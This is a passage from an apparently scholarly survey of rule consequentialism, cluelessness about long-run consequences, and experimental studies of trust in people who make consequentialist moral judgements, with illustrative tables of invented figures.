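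This makes the codes comparable, but the estimate has to come from something other than the code, such as the owners' expectations of one another. The plain rule also requires an owner to pay for burning even if the other two are already ruining the river.

### The charge of incoherence

If rule consequentialism doesn't collapse into act consequentialism, it must sometimes forbid the act that would do the most good. In an example from Robert Card, the rules forbid a judge to convict an innocent person, even on a rare occasion when the conviction would prevent a riot. Critics object that someone who chose the rules for their good results shouldn't follow them when breaking them would do more good. Richard Arneson made arguments of this kind against Hooker in 2005, and Card did so in 2007.

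Hooker replies that rule consequentialism claims only that people should select rules by their consequences and that the selected rules determine which acts are wrong. It does not claim that everyone should always maximise the good, so the judge does not violate the theory's own aim by acquitting. The judge also does not need to be motivated by a desire to maximise the good. A judge can want above all to act in ways that are impartially defensible, and can believe that keeping impartially justified rules meets that standard.

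Whether the reply works depends on why anyone should accept the theory. Someone who chooses rule consequentialism because she thinks maximising the good matters most has the aim that Hooker disowns. For her, the judge's acquittal defeats the purpose of the rules. Hooker therefore needs an argument for the theory that doesn't begin from consequentialism.

Brad Hooker uses the method of reflective equilibrium, adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. He argues that rule consequentialism fits confident moral judgements better than act consequentialism does, since rule consequentialism forbids breaking a promise for one extra unit of good. Ross's list of separate duties also fits these judgements, but rule consequentialism has a single impartial principle that explains why the duties belong on the list.

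The argument will not persuade anyone who, like Peter Singer, would rather give up an ordinary conviction than a principle. Dale Miller has similarly questioned whether people remain confident enough in their convictions, after reflection, to use them to choose between theories.

Other arguments also reach the theory without assuming a duty to maximise. Brandt imagined people with full information, roughly equal bargaining power and a normal mixture of selfish and unselfish concerns choosing a moral code for their society. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that the principles everyone could rationally will to be universal laws are the ones whose universal acceptance would make things go best. In his argument, though, the basic reason to follow these principles is that everyone could rationally will them, and their good results only help to identify them.

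Rajczi's *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* accepts that Hooker's reply defeats the usual incoherence objection, but offers another version based on moral reasons. Rule consequentialists prefer the code that would produce more good, which suggests that more good is better. If people have stronger moral reasons to do things that produce more good, the judge has most moral reason to convict. Rajczi argues that Hooker cannot avoid this objection by changing the argument for the theory, because the preference for more good is part of the theory itself.

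Rajczi does not think this refutes rule consequentialism. Its defenders can deny that moral reasons always increase with the amount of good, but they must then explain where the other reasons come from. Woodard (2022), in *Reasons for Rule Consequentialists*, suggests that they can come from the code itself. On this view, a person has a reason to keep promises because a code that requires it has better consequences than one that doesn't. Smart would say that this is the inference he could not understand, from the usefulness of a general rule to a reason for following it now.

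### Preventing disasters

Hooker's code is less rigid than the rules Smart attacked, because it includes a rule that people should prevent disasters even if they have to break other rules to do it. Teaching this rule does far more good than harm. It applies only when a great deal is at stake, whereas a duty to maximise the good would require breaking a promise for a gain of one unit of good.

In Hooker's view, preventing a small disaster can justify breaking a minor promise, but the disaster must be larger to justify stealing, and much larger to justify seriously injuring an innocent person. This partly answers the question, raised by McCloskey's sheriff case, of how great a harm would justify framing an innocent man. The threshold is very high, but Hooker doesn't give a number.

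Woodard tests the rule on a series of cases in which you have promised to celebrate a friend's birthday and can prevent some harm only by missing it. The harm ranges from tiny, when you should go to the party, to disastrous, when you should break your promise. The right answer changes somewhere in between, though it may be hard or even impossible to say where.

Woodard argues that the rule about disasters marks the point at which the reason to prevent harm outweighs the reason to keep the promise, and does not create a new kind of reason. You have a reason to prevent harm in every case, and it grows stronger as the harm gets worse, so it would be odd if a separate reason appeared when the harm became a disaster. Fiona Woollard, also writing in 2022, accepts that "disaster" is vague but denies that this is a defect in the theory. Ordinary moral judgement is uncertain in the same middle cases,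 so a theory that gave a precise answer there might fit it worse.

The disaster rule answers the charge of rule worship where it is most damaging, but the charge still applies, with less force, to smaller harms. If a harm falls just short of a disaster, the code requires people to let it happen rather than break a rule. Smart would ask why they should, when they can see that breaking the rule would do more good.

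The rule about preventing disasters may also apply more often than Hooker would like. In Smart's example, a man on a desert island promises a dying companion that he will give the companion's fortune to a jockey club. Hooker counts a death as a disaster, so if a hospital could save a life with the money, the code apparently requires the man to break his promise. But some charity could nearly always save a life with money that people have promised to spend on other things. If each such death counts as a disaster, the exception could override much of the rule about promises. Limiting the sacrifices that people must make doesn't help here, because the money was never the man's own.

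### Rules for people who don't accept them

The ideal code has to guide people in a world where most have never accepted it, and a rule that would be best if widely accepted may do great harm when others ignore it. Philosophers call this the ideal-world objection. Parfit's example is pacifism, which has good results if everyone practises it and terrible ones if some people are aggressive.

Hooker can answer some cases easily. He tests codes at 90% acceptance, so the ideal code must prepare people for aggressors and will permit self-defence. He also described a case in which ten people fall from a ship while ten others stand on deck, each able to throw lifejackets. If everyone on deck threw one, nobody would drown. One man throws his and sees the others doing nothing. A rule requiring one lifejacket from each person would let him stop, but the rule about disasters requires him to keep throwing.

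The owner on the polluted river needs a different answer because his sacrifice prevents nothing. Lyons thought it unfair to make people bear such burdens alone, and Douglas Portmore argued in 2017 that they may have no sufficient reason to bear them. Parfit replied that the best rules must do well at different levels of acceptance, and that one of them would be not to make sacrifices that do no good. This reply makes sense for the river, but it brings back rules that depend on what others do, and the three owners can all follow such rules and still ruin the river.

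More fanciful cases are harder to answer. In work from 2018, Abelard Podgorski considered worlds containing hidden devices that produce great happiness or misery once enough people accept some principle. In one such case, a gremlin will make everyone blissfully happy if at least 90% of people accept a rule requiring a jumping jack at noon, but until then it gives everyone a mild headache whenever somebody does one. The ideal code seems to include this rule, so rule consequentialism tells people to jump, even though hardly anyone has heard of the rule and jumping will only give everybody a headache.

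Choosing a different acceptance rate doesn't solve the problem, since the gremlin could respond to that rate instead. Weighting each rate by its probability may not solve it either. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching 90%, and the happiness is worth a million units, the rule has an expected benefit of about 1,000 units, which can outweigh the headaches. In this case, a rule that would be good for a society to teach is not good for a person to follow when nobody has been taught it.

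Hare would advise ignoring gremlins when choosing principles for ordinary life. That is reasonable for choosing what to teach, but Hooker also claims that the ideal code explains why acts are wrong. If its explanation is wrong in the gremlin's world, it may also be wrong in ours, even where the code gives the right answers.

### A hybrid of acts and rules

Hybrid consequentialism, a theory from 2024, responds to these cases by using the ideal code to help determine which character traits are virtues, rather than to decide directly which acts are right. Acting from a virtue makes the outcome better from the standpoint of the person acting.

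The theory ranks outcomes in two ways. An impartial observer, who does not act, ranks them by well-being and perhaps other goods such as fairness, and this ranking determines the ideal code. A person who must act counts the same goods, but also counts her acting from a virtuous trait as good relative to her. The right act is the one that does best on her own ranking.

A trait is a virtue if it has good results when other people share it, which connects it to the ideal code, and is also desirable in the world as it is. Trustworthiness meets both conditions, but a disposition to do jumping jacks for the gremlin meets only the first.

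The table applies the theory to four cases, using invented figures and valuing each life at 100 units. In the promise case, a parent has promised to take her two children to the park but could do slightly more good by taking a neighbour's three children instead. In the transplant case, a surgeon could save five patients by killing an orphan for his organs.

| Case | Good done by keeping the rule | Good done by breaking it | Extra value of acting from virtue | Right act |
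|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifejackets | 100 (stop after one) | 1,000 (keep throwing) | 20 | Keep throwing |
| Gremlin | −1 | 0 | 0 | Don't jump |
| Promise | 20 | 22 | 5 | Keep the promise |
| Transplant | 100 | 500 | More than 400 | Don't kill |

The theory gives the answer most people would expect in each case. It also avoids Rajczi's version of the incoherence objection, because the right act is always the one the agent has most reason to do. But the answers depend on the figures in the fourth column, which the theory does not supply. Hybrid consequentialism becomes act consequentialism if virtue has very little value, and it nearly always favours following the code if virtue has a great deal. The theory protects the orphan only if acting from virtue is worth more than four lives to the surgeon. For the man with the lifejackets, the virtue of doing only his fair share must be worth less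 than nine lives, or he should stop after one.

A defender of the hybrid could reply that Hooker's theory also leaves some weights open, such as how much priority to give the worst-off, and that reflective equilibrium could settle both sets of weights. But Hooker's weights help to choose one code for everyone, which then has to be applied as it stands, while the hybrid's weights can change the verdict in each case.

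Hooker had already criticised theories that assume from the start that an agent's own acts have a special value. He thinks such theories leave each of these assumptions unexplained, so a simpler theory that fits moral convictions equally well is better. He also doubts that it is worse for one person to do something bad than for two other people each to do something equally bad. The hybrid is less exposed to the first objection than some other theories because it derives the virtues from the ideal code, but it still has to assume that acting from a virtue adds value for the agent beyond the good that the virtue does.

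### Morality as a shared practice

In *Rule-consequentialism's essence and rationale*, Hooker (2026) restates his theory and discusses the objections of collapse, rule worship, incoherence and utopianism, his name for the ideal-world objection. He also considers several arguments for the theory, including the divine command argument that Berkeley relied on and the idea that morality is a social practice with a consequentialist purpose.

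Susan Wolf and David Copp developed the idea of a social practice. Wolf argued in 2016 that the point of morality may be to bring about the greatest good without this being the point of anyone's life. Copp held that a moral code should enable the members of a society to meet their needs, pursue their values and live together with little conflict. Rawls had said something similar about promising and punishment, but Wolf and Copp applied the idea to morality as a whole, including acts such as killing that can be defined without a practice.

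On this view, asking whether to keep a moral rule when breaking it would do more good is like asking whether a judge should acquit when a conviction would do more good. The institution's purpose explains its rules but doesn't permit everyone to pursue that purpose directly. In his 2020 chapter, Hooker agreed with this picture of morality but thought it needed support from the same method of reflective equilibrium. An act consequentialist who sees morality as a standard for judging acts, discovered rather than created, has no reason to accept the picture.

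## Unknown long-run consequences, 2000–2026

Hooker's ideal code would shape whole generations, and nobody can foresee most of its consequences. Single acts raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale, as Moore admitted in 1903.

### Ripples on a pond

In his half of the book he wrote with Williams, Smart asked readers to imagine the whole future that each act would lead to, and to choose the act whose future they would prefer as benevolent people. He thought they could normally ignore the distant future, because consequences shrink to nothing "like the furthermost ripples on a pond" after a stone falls in.

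Smart noticed an exception to his "ripples" assumption, that an act's remote effects shrink over time. If Adam and Eve have a child, their happy descendants may go on without limit, and if they don't, the human race ends. The remote effects of their choice never shrink, but they can choose sensibly without knowing the details, as long as they expect each generation to be happy on the whole. Smart thought ordinary parents had no such guide, because ecological limits would settle the size of the future population. If one couple had no remote descendants, other people would have more, and there was no reason to expect either group of descendants to be happier. He admitted that he could not prove the "ripples" assumption, but added that if it was false, theories like Ross's, which include a duty to do good, would be in trouble too.

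Greaves (2016) argues in *Cluelessness* that the effects of an act do not die out over time. Suppose she stops on her way home to help an old lady across the road. Both of them then reach every later point on their journeys at slightly different times, and so delay or speed up other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg. The different child does different things for a lifetime and affects who else is born, so the number of people affected grows with each generation.

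Greaves thinks the theory of random walks makes it very unlikely that the good and bad effects will cancel out. If each remote effect adds or subtracts one unit at random, 100 effects leave the total about 8 units from zero on average, and 10,000 effects leave it about 80 units away. The total tends to get further from zero as the number of effects grows, even though it shrinks as a proportion of that number. It will therefore almost certainly be larger than the benefit to one old lady, and Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping her will turn out for the best.

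### Right acts and rational acts

Smart called the rescue of Hitler rational, because it was the best act on the evidence, but not right, because another act would have had better results. He made a similar point about the nursery rhyme in which a kingdom falls for want of a horseshoe nail. The blacksmith's carelessness was very wrong because of its results, but he had no reason to expect them, and heavy blame might make him so nervous that he shod even more horses badly.

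If Greaves is right, every act resembles the rescue of Hitler in one respect, which is that whether it was right depends on events that nobody could have predicted. This makes it more important to decide which of Smart's two words should guide people. Smart's rough formula was that it is rational to try to do the right act. In 1991 the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson described a case in which this would be terrible advice. A doctor can give a patient with a skin complaint any of three drugs. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but the doctor can't tell which is which. With invented figures:

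| Drug | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 10 | −1,000 | −495 |
| C | −1,000 | 10 | −495 |

She should obviously prescribe A, even though she knows that A is not the right act in Smart's sense, because either B or C would do more good. A doctor who tried to do the right act would have to risk the patient's life.

Smart had seen the problem and corrected his formula by adding that a rational person maximises the probable benefit, which is different from choosing the act that will probably have the most benefit. Many act utilitarians go further and make expected value the standard of right action. Those who keep the actual-consequence standard can still say that the doctor should choose A, but that advice does not come from their standard.

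### Lenman's argument

The British philosopher James Lenman turned the old worry about remote effects into an argument against consequentialism itself, in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). He imagined a bandit in what is now southern Germany, about a century before Christ, who has killed everyone else in a village but spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) sets out the argument in nine steps, which reduce to six:

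1. Many acts affect who will ever exist. Killing people and having children do so directly, and countless trivial acts do so by changing when other people meet and conceive.
2. The effects of such acts spread through history, and nobody can trace them. The part that people can foresee is "a drop in the ocean".
3. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
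4. So if consequentialism is true, people have almost no idea whether most of their important acts are right.
5. This includes Hitler's starting the Holocaust, which changed who was born afterwards on an enormous scale.
6. But people do know that Hitler acted wrongly. So consequentialism is false.

One reply to the second step is that history may be less sensitive to small changes than this step requires, since the Holocaust might have happened even if Hitler had never been born. That may be true of a particular event, but it doesn't make the rest of the future predictable. Another reply is to count fewer things as consequences. In ordinary speech, a free choice or a coincidence breaks the causal chain, so a friend who gives someone steak knives does not cause a stabbing later committed with them. On this narrower view, the bandit did not cause Hitler's crimes. But the view doesn't fit the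 reasons consequentialists usually have for helping people. Someone deciding whether to give to famine relief has the same reason to give whether a drought or a corrupt government caused the famine.

Consequentialists can also question whether ignorance counts against a theory. Suppose a woman must press one of two unmarked buttons, knowing only that one will prevent an epidemic. Consequentialism gives her no help, but nobody would conclude that the epidemic doesn't matter. Dorsey (2012) argues in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* that the argument should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about knowledge troubles people who believe in a mind-independent world. This is a fair answer to the fourth step, but the sixth relies on something people are sure they know. The best response is probably that they know Hitler's motives and the foreseeable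 results of his acts were appalling, but not whether the total consequences of those acts will be good or bad.

That response depends on rejecting the third step in favour of expected value. Lenman doubted that this would help. If the reason for following expected value is that doing so leads to the best actual results, a consequentialist needs to know something about actual results, which is the knowledge we lack. Jackson's example of the doctor suggests a different reason. She prescribes A because, on her evidence, it is worth more than a gamble on her patient's life, even though she knows that it will not have the best result.

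Lenman also thought that reasons based on foreseeable consequences are extremely weak because so much more is at stake in the consequences we cannot foresee. The MIT notes answer that a human life does not become less valuable because other lives are at stake. Saving one person from a flood in which thousands drown does as much good as saving one person from a pond.

### Whether there is anything to know

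Lenman's bandit doesn't know what would have happened if he had killed the woman, but the argument depends on the assumption that something in particular would have happened. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hájek (2024) thinks this assumption is a far worse problem for consequentialism than cluelessness. Comparing the consequences of two acts, only one of which anyone performs, requires counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened otherwise. Hájek finds the assumptions about counterfactuals behind consequentialism startling.

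If a coin that was never tossed had been tossed, it would have landed heads or tails. But if the toss would have been a matter of chance, it is hard to see what could make it true that the coin would have landed heads. Consequentialism requires a fact of this kind about every act a person might have done, and about each of its effects until the end of history. Eggleston's scheme assumes that there are such facts, since each available act in it leads to one possible world. Greaves assumes determinism at the start of her paper, so that there is always a fact about what each act would lead to, though she doesn't think her conclusions depend on this assumption.

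Smart considered indeterminism in 1973 and gave two replies. The first was that there would normally be so many chance events that they would roughly cancel out, which is open to the objection from random walks. The second was that a rational choice requires only that some consequences be more probable than others. This reply is better, because expected value requires a probability for each possible outcome, not a fact about which one would have occurred. A bet on a coin that would have had an even chance of landing heads has a definite expected value, even if there is no fact about how it would have landed. The actual-consequence form of act utilitarianism can't use the second reply, which gives its defenders another reason to move to expected value. Hájek thinks the difficulties quickly extend to several other moral theories.

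### Patterns of action

In *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), Joanna Burch-Brown used statistics to argue that Lenman was too pessimistic. She held that people have good reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and so good reason to recommend strategies based on them.

A pattern of acts can be predictable even when the individual acts are not. To use invented figures, suppose that saving a life does 1 unit of visible good, and that each rescue also has remote effects worth either +1,000 or −1,000, with even odds and independently of other rescues.

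| Lives saved | Visible good | Typical size of the combined remote effects | Chance that the total is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 84% |
| 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 98% |

Nobody can tell which rescues will do more good than harm in the long run, but a society that saves four million lives can be nearly certain that it has done good overall. This is because the visible good grows in proportion to the number of rescues, while the random effects grow only with the square root of that number.

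The reasoning depends on the odds being even. If the remote effects of saving a life were worse than those of not saving one by an average of 2 units, they would lower the total by 2 for every life saved, and the more lives people saved, the more certain they could be of doing harm. Repetition removes the uncertainty that comes from luck, but not the uncertainty about whether the remote effects tend to be better or worse.

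### Simple and complex cluelessness

Greaves separates these two kinds of uncertainty. One could imagine that helping the old lady across the road leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but one could equally imagine that not helping her does. Greaves argues that neither story is more plausible, so a reasonable person gives them equal probability. They then contribute nothing to the difference in expected value, and the visible benefit decides the matter. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it poses no problem for consequentialists or anyone else.

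Lenman had objected that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, according to which people should give equal probability to possibilities that their evidence does not distinguish. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. Suppose someone knows only that a book's cover has a single colour. The probability that it is red is 1/2 if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/4 if they are red, blue, green and yellow. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but argues that some restricted version must be true. A person who knows only that a coin has two sides should surely give heads a probability of 1/2, and doctors who interpret medical trials in the standard way start from similar assumptions. She admits that nobody yet knows how to state the restriction.

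Matching stories are not always available. In what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, there are reasons to think that one act will tend to have much better unforeseeable consequences, other reasons to think that its alternative will, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that distributes bednets to prevent malaria. Evaluators estimate its value mainly from the deaths it prevents among children under five. But saving children also affects population size, because they may have children themselves and because lower child mortality tends to change how many children families have. Some people argue that the world has too many people and others that it has too few. Outside funding for health care might also make governments less likely to provide it and citizens less likely to demand it. These arguments are not symmetrical, so no principle of indifference makes them cancel.

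Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than Greaves thinks. Even Greaves's own example of a simple case, helping an old lady across the road, can be made to look complex. Helping her may encourage passers-by to be kind, or encourage frail people to cross dangerous roads, and holding up traffic may have effects of its own. These tendencies, however slight, don't match. Greaves accepts that choices such as which job to take, whether to have children and whether to give up caffeine have the structure of complex cases. She notes that these choices don't much bother most people, and suggests that either they are right to treat the charity case just as calmly or she has not yet found what makes it disturbing.

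### When the odds are not exactly even

The difference between the cases depends on how exactly a person can state the odds. Suppose that saving a life is worth +1 compared with doing nothing, and that its remote effects will be worth either +1,000 or −1,000. If p is the probability that they are good:

Expected value = 1 + 1,000p − 1,000(1 − p) = 2,000p − 999

| Probability that the remote effects are good | Expected value of saving the life |
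|---|---|
| 0.49 | −19 |
| 0.4995 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +1 |
| 0.51 | +21 |

If the stories match perfectly, p is 0.5 and the total is +1. If the evidence only places p somewhere between 0.49 and 0.51, the total runs from −19 to +21, and the visible benefit no longer settles whether to save the life. If the remote effects were worth only +10 or −10, the same range would give totals between +0.8 and +1.2, and saving the life would be better at every probability in that range. This is a partial answer to Yim, because small everyday choices may have lopsided tendencies that are too weak to outweigh their visible effects. But it only helps if the range is narrow enough relative to the stakes, which may be very large.

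A defender of ordinary expected value theory can reply that a rational person settles on one probability, such as 0.503, and acts on it. Greaves takes this reply seriously. It makes the calculation easy, but someone else with the same evidence could settle on 0.497 and reach the opposite conclusion, and neither could show that the other was mistaken. Smart had a similar worry. He thought utilitarianism would lack a secure theoretical basis until someone found a way to assign objective probabilities to events, which he was not sure how to do. He noted that ordinary prudence had the same weakness.

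If people should instead keep the whole range, called imprecise credences, they need a new rule for deciding. Greaves considers three, which give different verdicts on the rescue:

| Rule | Verdict when the total runs from −19 to +21 | Her objection or reason for favouring it |
|---|---|---|
| An act is permissible unless another is better on every probability in the range | Both saving the life and doing nothing are permissible | This makes the choice like picking between two equally good meals, which troubles nobody |
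| An act is permissible only if no other is better on any probability in the range | Both are wrong | If everything is wrong, a person may as well pick at random |
| An act is definitely permissible or definitely wrong only if every probability in the range agrees | Neither act has a definite status | This best explains why the choice feels so uncomfortable |

None of them implies that a person should save the life, although most people would be far more confident that she should than that any theory about imprecise credences is correct.

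### Two charities

Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) used the first and most permissive of these rules, maximality, to challenge the advice of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. Mogensen compared the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. He argued that if long-run effects matter most and people's probabilities about them are very imprecise, a donor who wants to do the most good need not prefer the malaria charity. He concluded that no compelling decision theory supports the usual rankings of charities while giving weight to the long run and reflecting how little people know about it.

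Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, put illustrative numbers on the case. Preventing malaria does 10 units of good for one child, and granting a wish does 1 unit for another. Future generations lose 100 units if the world's resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance of their running out is 30% if the donor grants the wish. If she pays for bednets, the chance could be from 30% to 80%, because of the effects on population.

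| Donation | Immediate good | Expected value for future generations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 10 | between −70 and +5 | between −60 and +15 |
| Wish | 1 | +5 | 6 |

Bednets are the better donation if the chance of depletion is below 36% and the worse one if it is above. The evidence doesn't show whether it is above or below that figure, so maximality permits either donation.

This reasoning may permit too much. A charity that spread malaria would also affect population, in the opposite direction, and the range for its total effect would also include zero. If someone is uncertain enough that she need not prefer funding bednets to granting a wish, it is not obvious why funding the malaria-spreading charity would be wrong. An act utilitarian can take this as a reason to doubt that the range is so wide. She can also accept that consequences settle so little, but then the theory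 loses much of its practical point.

### Setting aside what nobody can estimate

Kollin and his co-authors try to recover the common-sense verdict by changing the theory. They propose that people "bracket" the consequences about which they are clueless, leaving them out and choosing on the basis of the rest. If the donor brackets the effects on future generations, bednets do better by 10 units to 1. Bracketing does not give people less weight because they will live later, or ignore outcomes because they are improbable, so a donor who could estimate an effect on the distant future would have to count it.

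They consider two versions. In bottom-up bracketing, a person leaves out each individual for whom she can't tell which option is better, and adds up the effects on everyone else. In top-down bracketing, she looks for the largest groups of people for whom she can compare the options, and chooses an option if it is better for every one of those groups. Both versions favour the bednets, but the bottom-up version can go badly wrong. In the next example, the probability of rain could be anything from 0 to 100%. The numbers come from Kollin and colleagues, and the names and the weather are invented.

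| | Dev | Bea | Cal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X, rain | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Plan X, dry | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Plan Y, rain | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Plan Y, dry | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Plan Y does more good whether or not it rains. But Bea does better under X if it rains and under Y if it doesn't, and the reverse is true of Cal, so bottom-up bracketing leaves both of them out and chooses X because of Dev's single unit. Top-down bracketing avoids this mistake and favours Y, because the plans can be compared for the whole group even though they can't be compared for Bea or Cal individually.

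The top-down version also has an odd feature. Suppose there is a fourth person, Dee, who like Dev gets 1 unit from X and nothing from Y. Taken as separate pairs, Dev and Bea favour X, and so do Cal and Dee. Yet all four together favour Y, by 20 units to 12. Kollin and his colleagues defend this by arguing that Bea's and Cal's interests clearly favour one option only when combined.

Both versions can also rank options in a circle. Suppose Dev and Bea are the only people affected by three options, and the probability of rain is again unknown:

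| Option | Dev | Bea, if it rains | Bea, if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Whether A or B is better for Bea depends on the weather, so the choice rests on Dev's interests, which favour A. The same is true of B and C, where Dev's interests favour B. Between C and A, Bea gains at least 8 from C while Dev loses only 2, so C is preferred. These preferences form a cycle, and someone who held them might accept a series of trades that left her with a slightly worse version of what she started with.

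Kollin and his co-authors answer that she should plan the whole series in advance. She first rules out every plan that ordinary expected value reasoning would reject on all the probabilities, which removes the losing trades, and then uses bracketing to choose among the remaining plans. This sometimes requires her to choose against bracketing's ranking of the final outcomes. They admit that their method may also fail to recommend gathering information that seems worth having. For instance, a donor who has left out the effects of bednets on population may see no reason to pay for a study of them.

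It is also unclear who the individuals are. Since almost any act changes who will be born, some happy people will exist only if the donor buys bednets, and others only if she grants the wish. If existing benefits them, each act is clearly better for the people it creates, so the verdicts conflict. The 2025 paper suggests comparing regions of space and time instead, whoever occupies them. That avoids the conflict, but people usually think well-being matters because of the person who has it, not because of where it occurs. *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, published in August 2026 under the pseudonym Impartial Partially, defended the person-by-person version despite the objections to it.

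Bracketing usually favours help for people alive now, which puts it at odds with longtermism, the view that an act's effects on the far future matter most. Longtermists reply with Smart's point about Adam and Eve, that some events, such as human extinction, have predictable consequences for all later time. Kollin and his colleagues answer that we can know an event would be bad without knowing how to prevent it. Cutting the number of nuclear weapons could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, and research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone make a biological weapon.

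An act utilitarian can't adopt bracketing as her criterion of rightness without giving up the claim that total well-being decides which acts are right. She could adopt it as a decision procedure, but she would ordinarily defend a procedure by saying that it leads to better results, and bracketing is for cases in which nobody can tell which act would have better results.

### Whether rules escape the problem

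*On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) observes that rule consequentialism arguably solves the problem of unknown consequences for individuals, since a person who has a rule for her situation need not work out the expected value of each option, but that somebody still has to find out which policy is best, given the same uncertainty about the world. Anna can keep her promise to Ben without estimating the long-run effects, but only if she already knows that the ideal code requires her to keep it.

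Rules may be easier to assess than acts, because societies have lived with rules against murder and theft for thousands of years, whereas nobody has observed the long-run effects of a single promise. Burch-Brown's argument also fits rules well, since a rule produces a pattern of acts. But historical evidence covers effects over centuries at most, and it can't separate the effects of a rule from those of everything else that happened. Nor does the larger scale of a rule's effects reduce the uncertainty. If the expected value of saving one life lies between −19 and +21, a code that leads people to save a million lives has an expected value between −19 million and +21 million. The codes that moral teachers choose between differ in their effects on population, government and family life, which are the effects that Greaves found hard to weigh.

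Hooker's test uses expected value to choose the ideal code, so it inherits the difficulty. He could extend his tie-breaking rule, which favours the code closer to conventional morality, to codes that nobody can rank. The extension needs some defence, because two codes that nobody can rank are not tied. If they were, a small improvement to one would make it the better code. Hooker justifies the rule on the ground that most unforeseen effects of large changes seem to be bad. That may fit the record over decades, but it is a claim about the effects people are worst at predicting. An act utilitarian could also default to conventional morality when she cannot work out which act is best, so the default gives Hooker's view no advantage over hers.

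Ignorance of long-run consequences may also weaken Hooker's appeal to confident convictions. On his theory, breaking a promise for one extra unit of good is wrong because of what would happen if nearly everyone accepted one moral code rather than another. People who feel sure that it is wrong have never investigated those consequences, so it is unclear why their confidence should be evidence for the theory. Hooker could reply that people often know that something is true without knowing why, as they knew that willow bark relieved pain long before chemists explained it. But they learned this by trying it, and nobody has tried rival moral codes on whole societies for long enough to compare the results.

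Lenman suggested that people should ordinarily not treat the invisible consequences of their acts as a matter of moral concern. A theory that gives promises a force of their own can then require Anna to keep hers, whatever the distant future holds. But most such theories, including Ross's, also give some weight to doing good, and Ross expected people to weigh it against their promises. If the good at stake could be anything from −19 to +21, he can't say which duty is weightier unless he leaves out the far future, and an act utilitarian may be able to leave it out for the same reason.

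## Evidence on trust and rule-breaking, 2016–2026

Psychologists can measure some of the nearer effects that both sides rely on, though nobody can measure what an act does to later centuries. Hodgson and Harsanyi argued that people would have less reason to trust act utilitarians, and many act utilitarians accept enough of this argument to recommend firm rules. Since 2016, experimenters have tested whether people place less trust in those who judge by consequences, and whether such people deserve less trust.

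### Money sent to strangers

In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) told American volunteers how two strangers had answered the footbridge case. A runaway trolley will kill five workers unless Adam pushes a large man off a bridge into its path, killing him. One stranger said that Adam should push, because it is better to save five lives than one. The other said that killing is just wrong, even if it has good consequences. Psychologists label the first answer "consequentialist" or "utilitarian" and the second "deontological".

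In the first study, 195 people rated the stranger who rejected the killing as much more trustworthy. The effect size (d) was 1.07, so the gap was slightly larger than the typical spread of the ratings. But the raters had no money at stake, so the researchers also used a trust game. An investor receives a small sum, at most 30 cents in one version, and can send any part of it to a partner. The experimenters multiply what she sends, and the partner decides how much to give back. She gains only if the partner returns more than she sent.

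| Case | People | Share sent to a partner who rejected the killing | Share sent to a partner who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, imaginary money | 219 | 63% | 40% |
| Footbridge, real money | 144 | 59% | 40% |
| Trapdoor: a switch drops the man onto the track | 101 | 67% | 56% |
| Switch: the trolley goes down a side track and kills one worker | 122 | 53% | 59% |
| Soldier: a commander kills a trapped man who begs not to be left to torturers | 145 | 51% | 64% |

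The effect was smaller in stricter tests. It was 0.73 when people used imaginary money and saw both partners, 0.46 when they used real money and saw only one, and 0.31 in a later footbridge test that was part of a study with 740 participants. Even in the real-money study, people sent about a third less to a partner who would push.

Act utilitarianism gives the same verdict in the footbridge and switch cases, since one person dies instead of five in both, so people who distrust anyone who counts lives should also distrust a partner who would turn the trolley. But the difference in the switch row was not statistically significant, and in the larger study 64% of people given that case preferred a partner who would turn it. The authors concluded that people react to a willingness to use someone as a mere means. In a follow-up to the soldier case, with 454 people, participants placed more trust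 in whoever did as the soldier asked, whether or not he wanted to be killed. This differs from Harsanyi's concern, which was about people who break promises for small gains.

Everett and his colleagues also tested something close to Hare's view that a good person feels guilty about breaking a principle even when she should break it. Some partners said their decision had been very difficult, and others said it had been very easy. People rated a partner who accepted the killing as more moral if the partner said the choice had been difficult (d = 0.55), but they did not send that partner significantly more money.

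Dries Bostyn and Arne Roets, psychologists at Ghent University, ran two similar studies at about the same time without knowing of Everett's. They published them in 2017 as a replication. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists it as successful. Their second study used a public goods game, in which players pay into a common pot that the experimenters enlarge and divide equally. People again expected more of partners who had rejected the sacrifice.

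### Trusting people who agree

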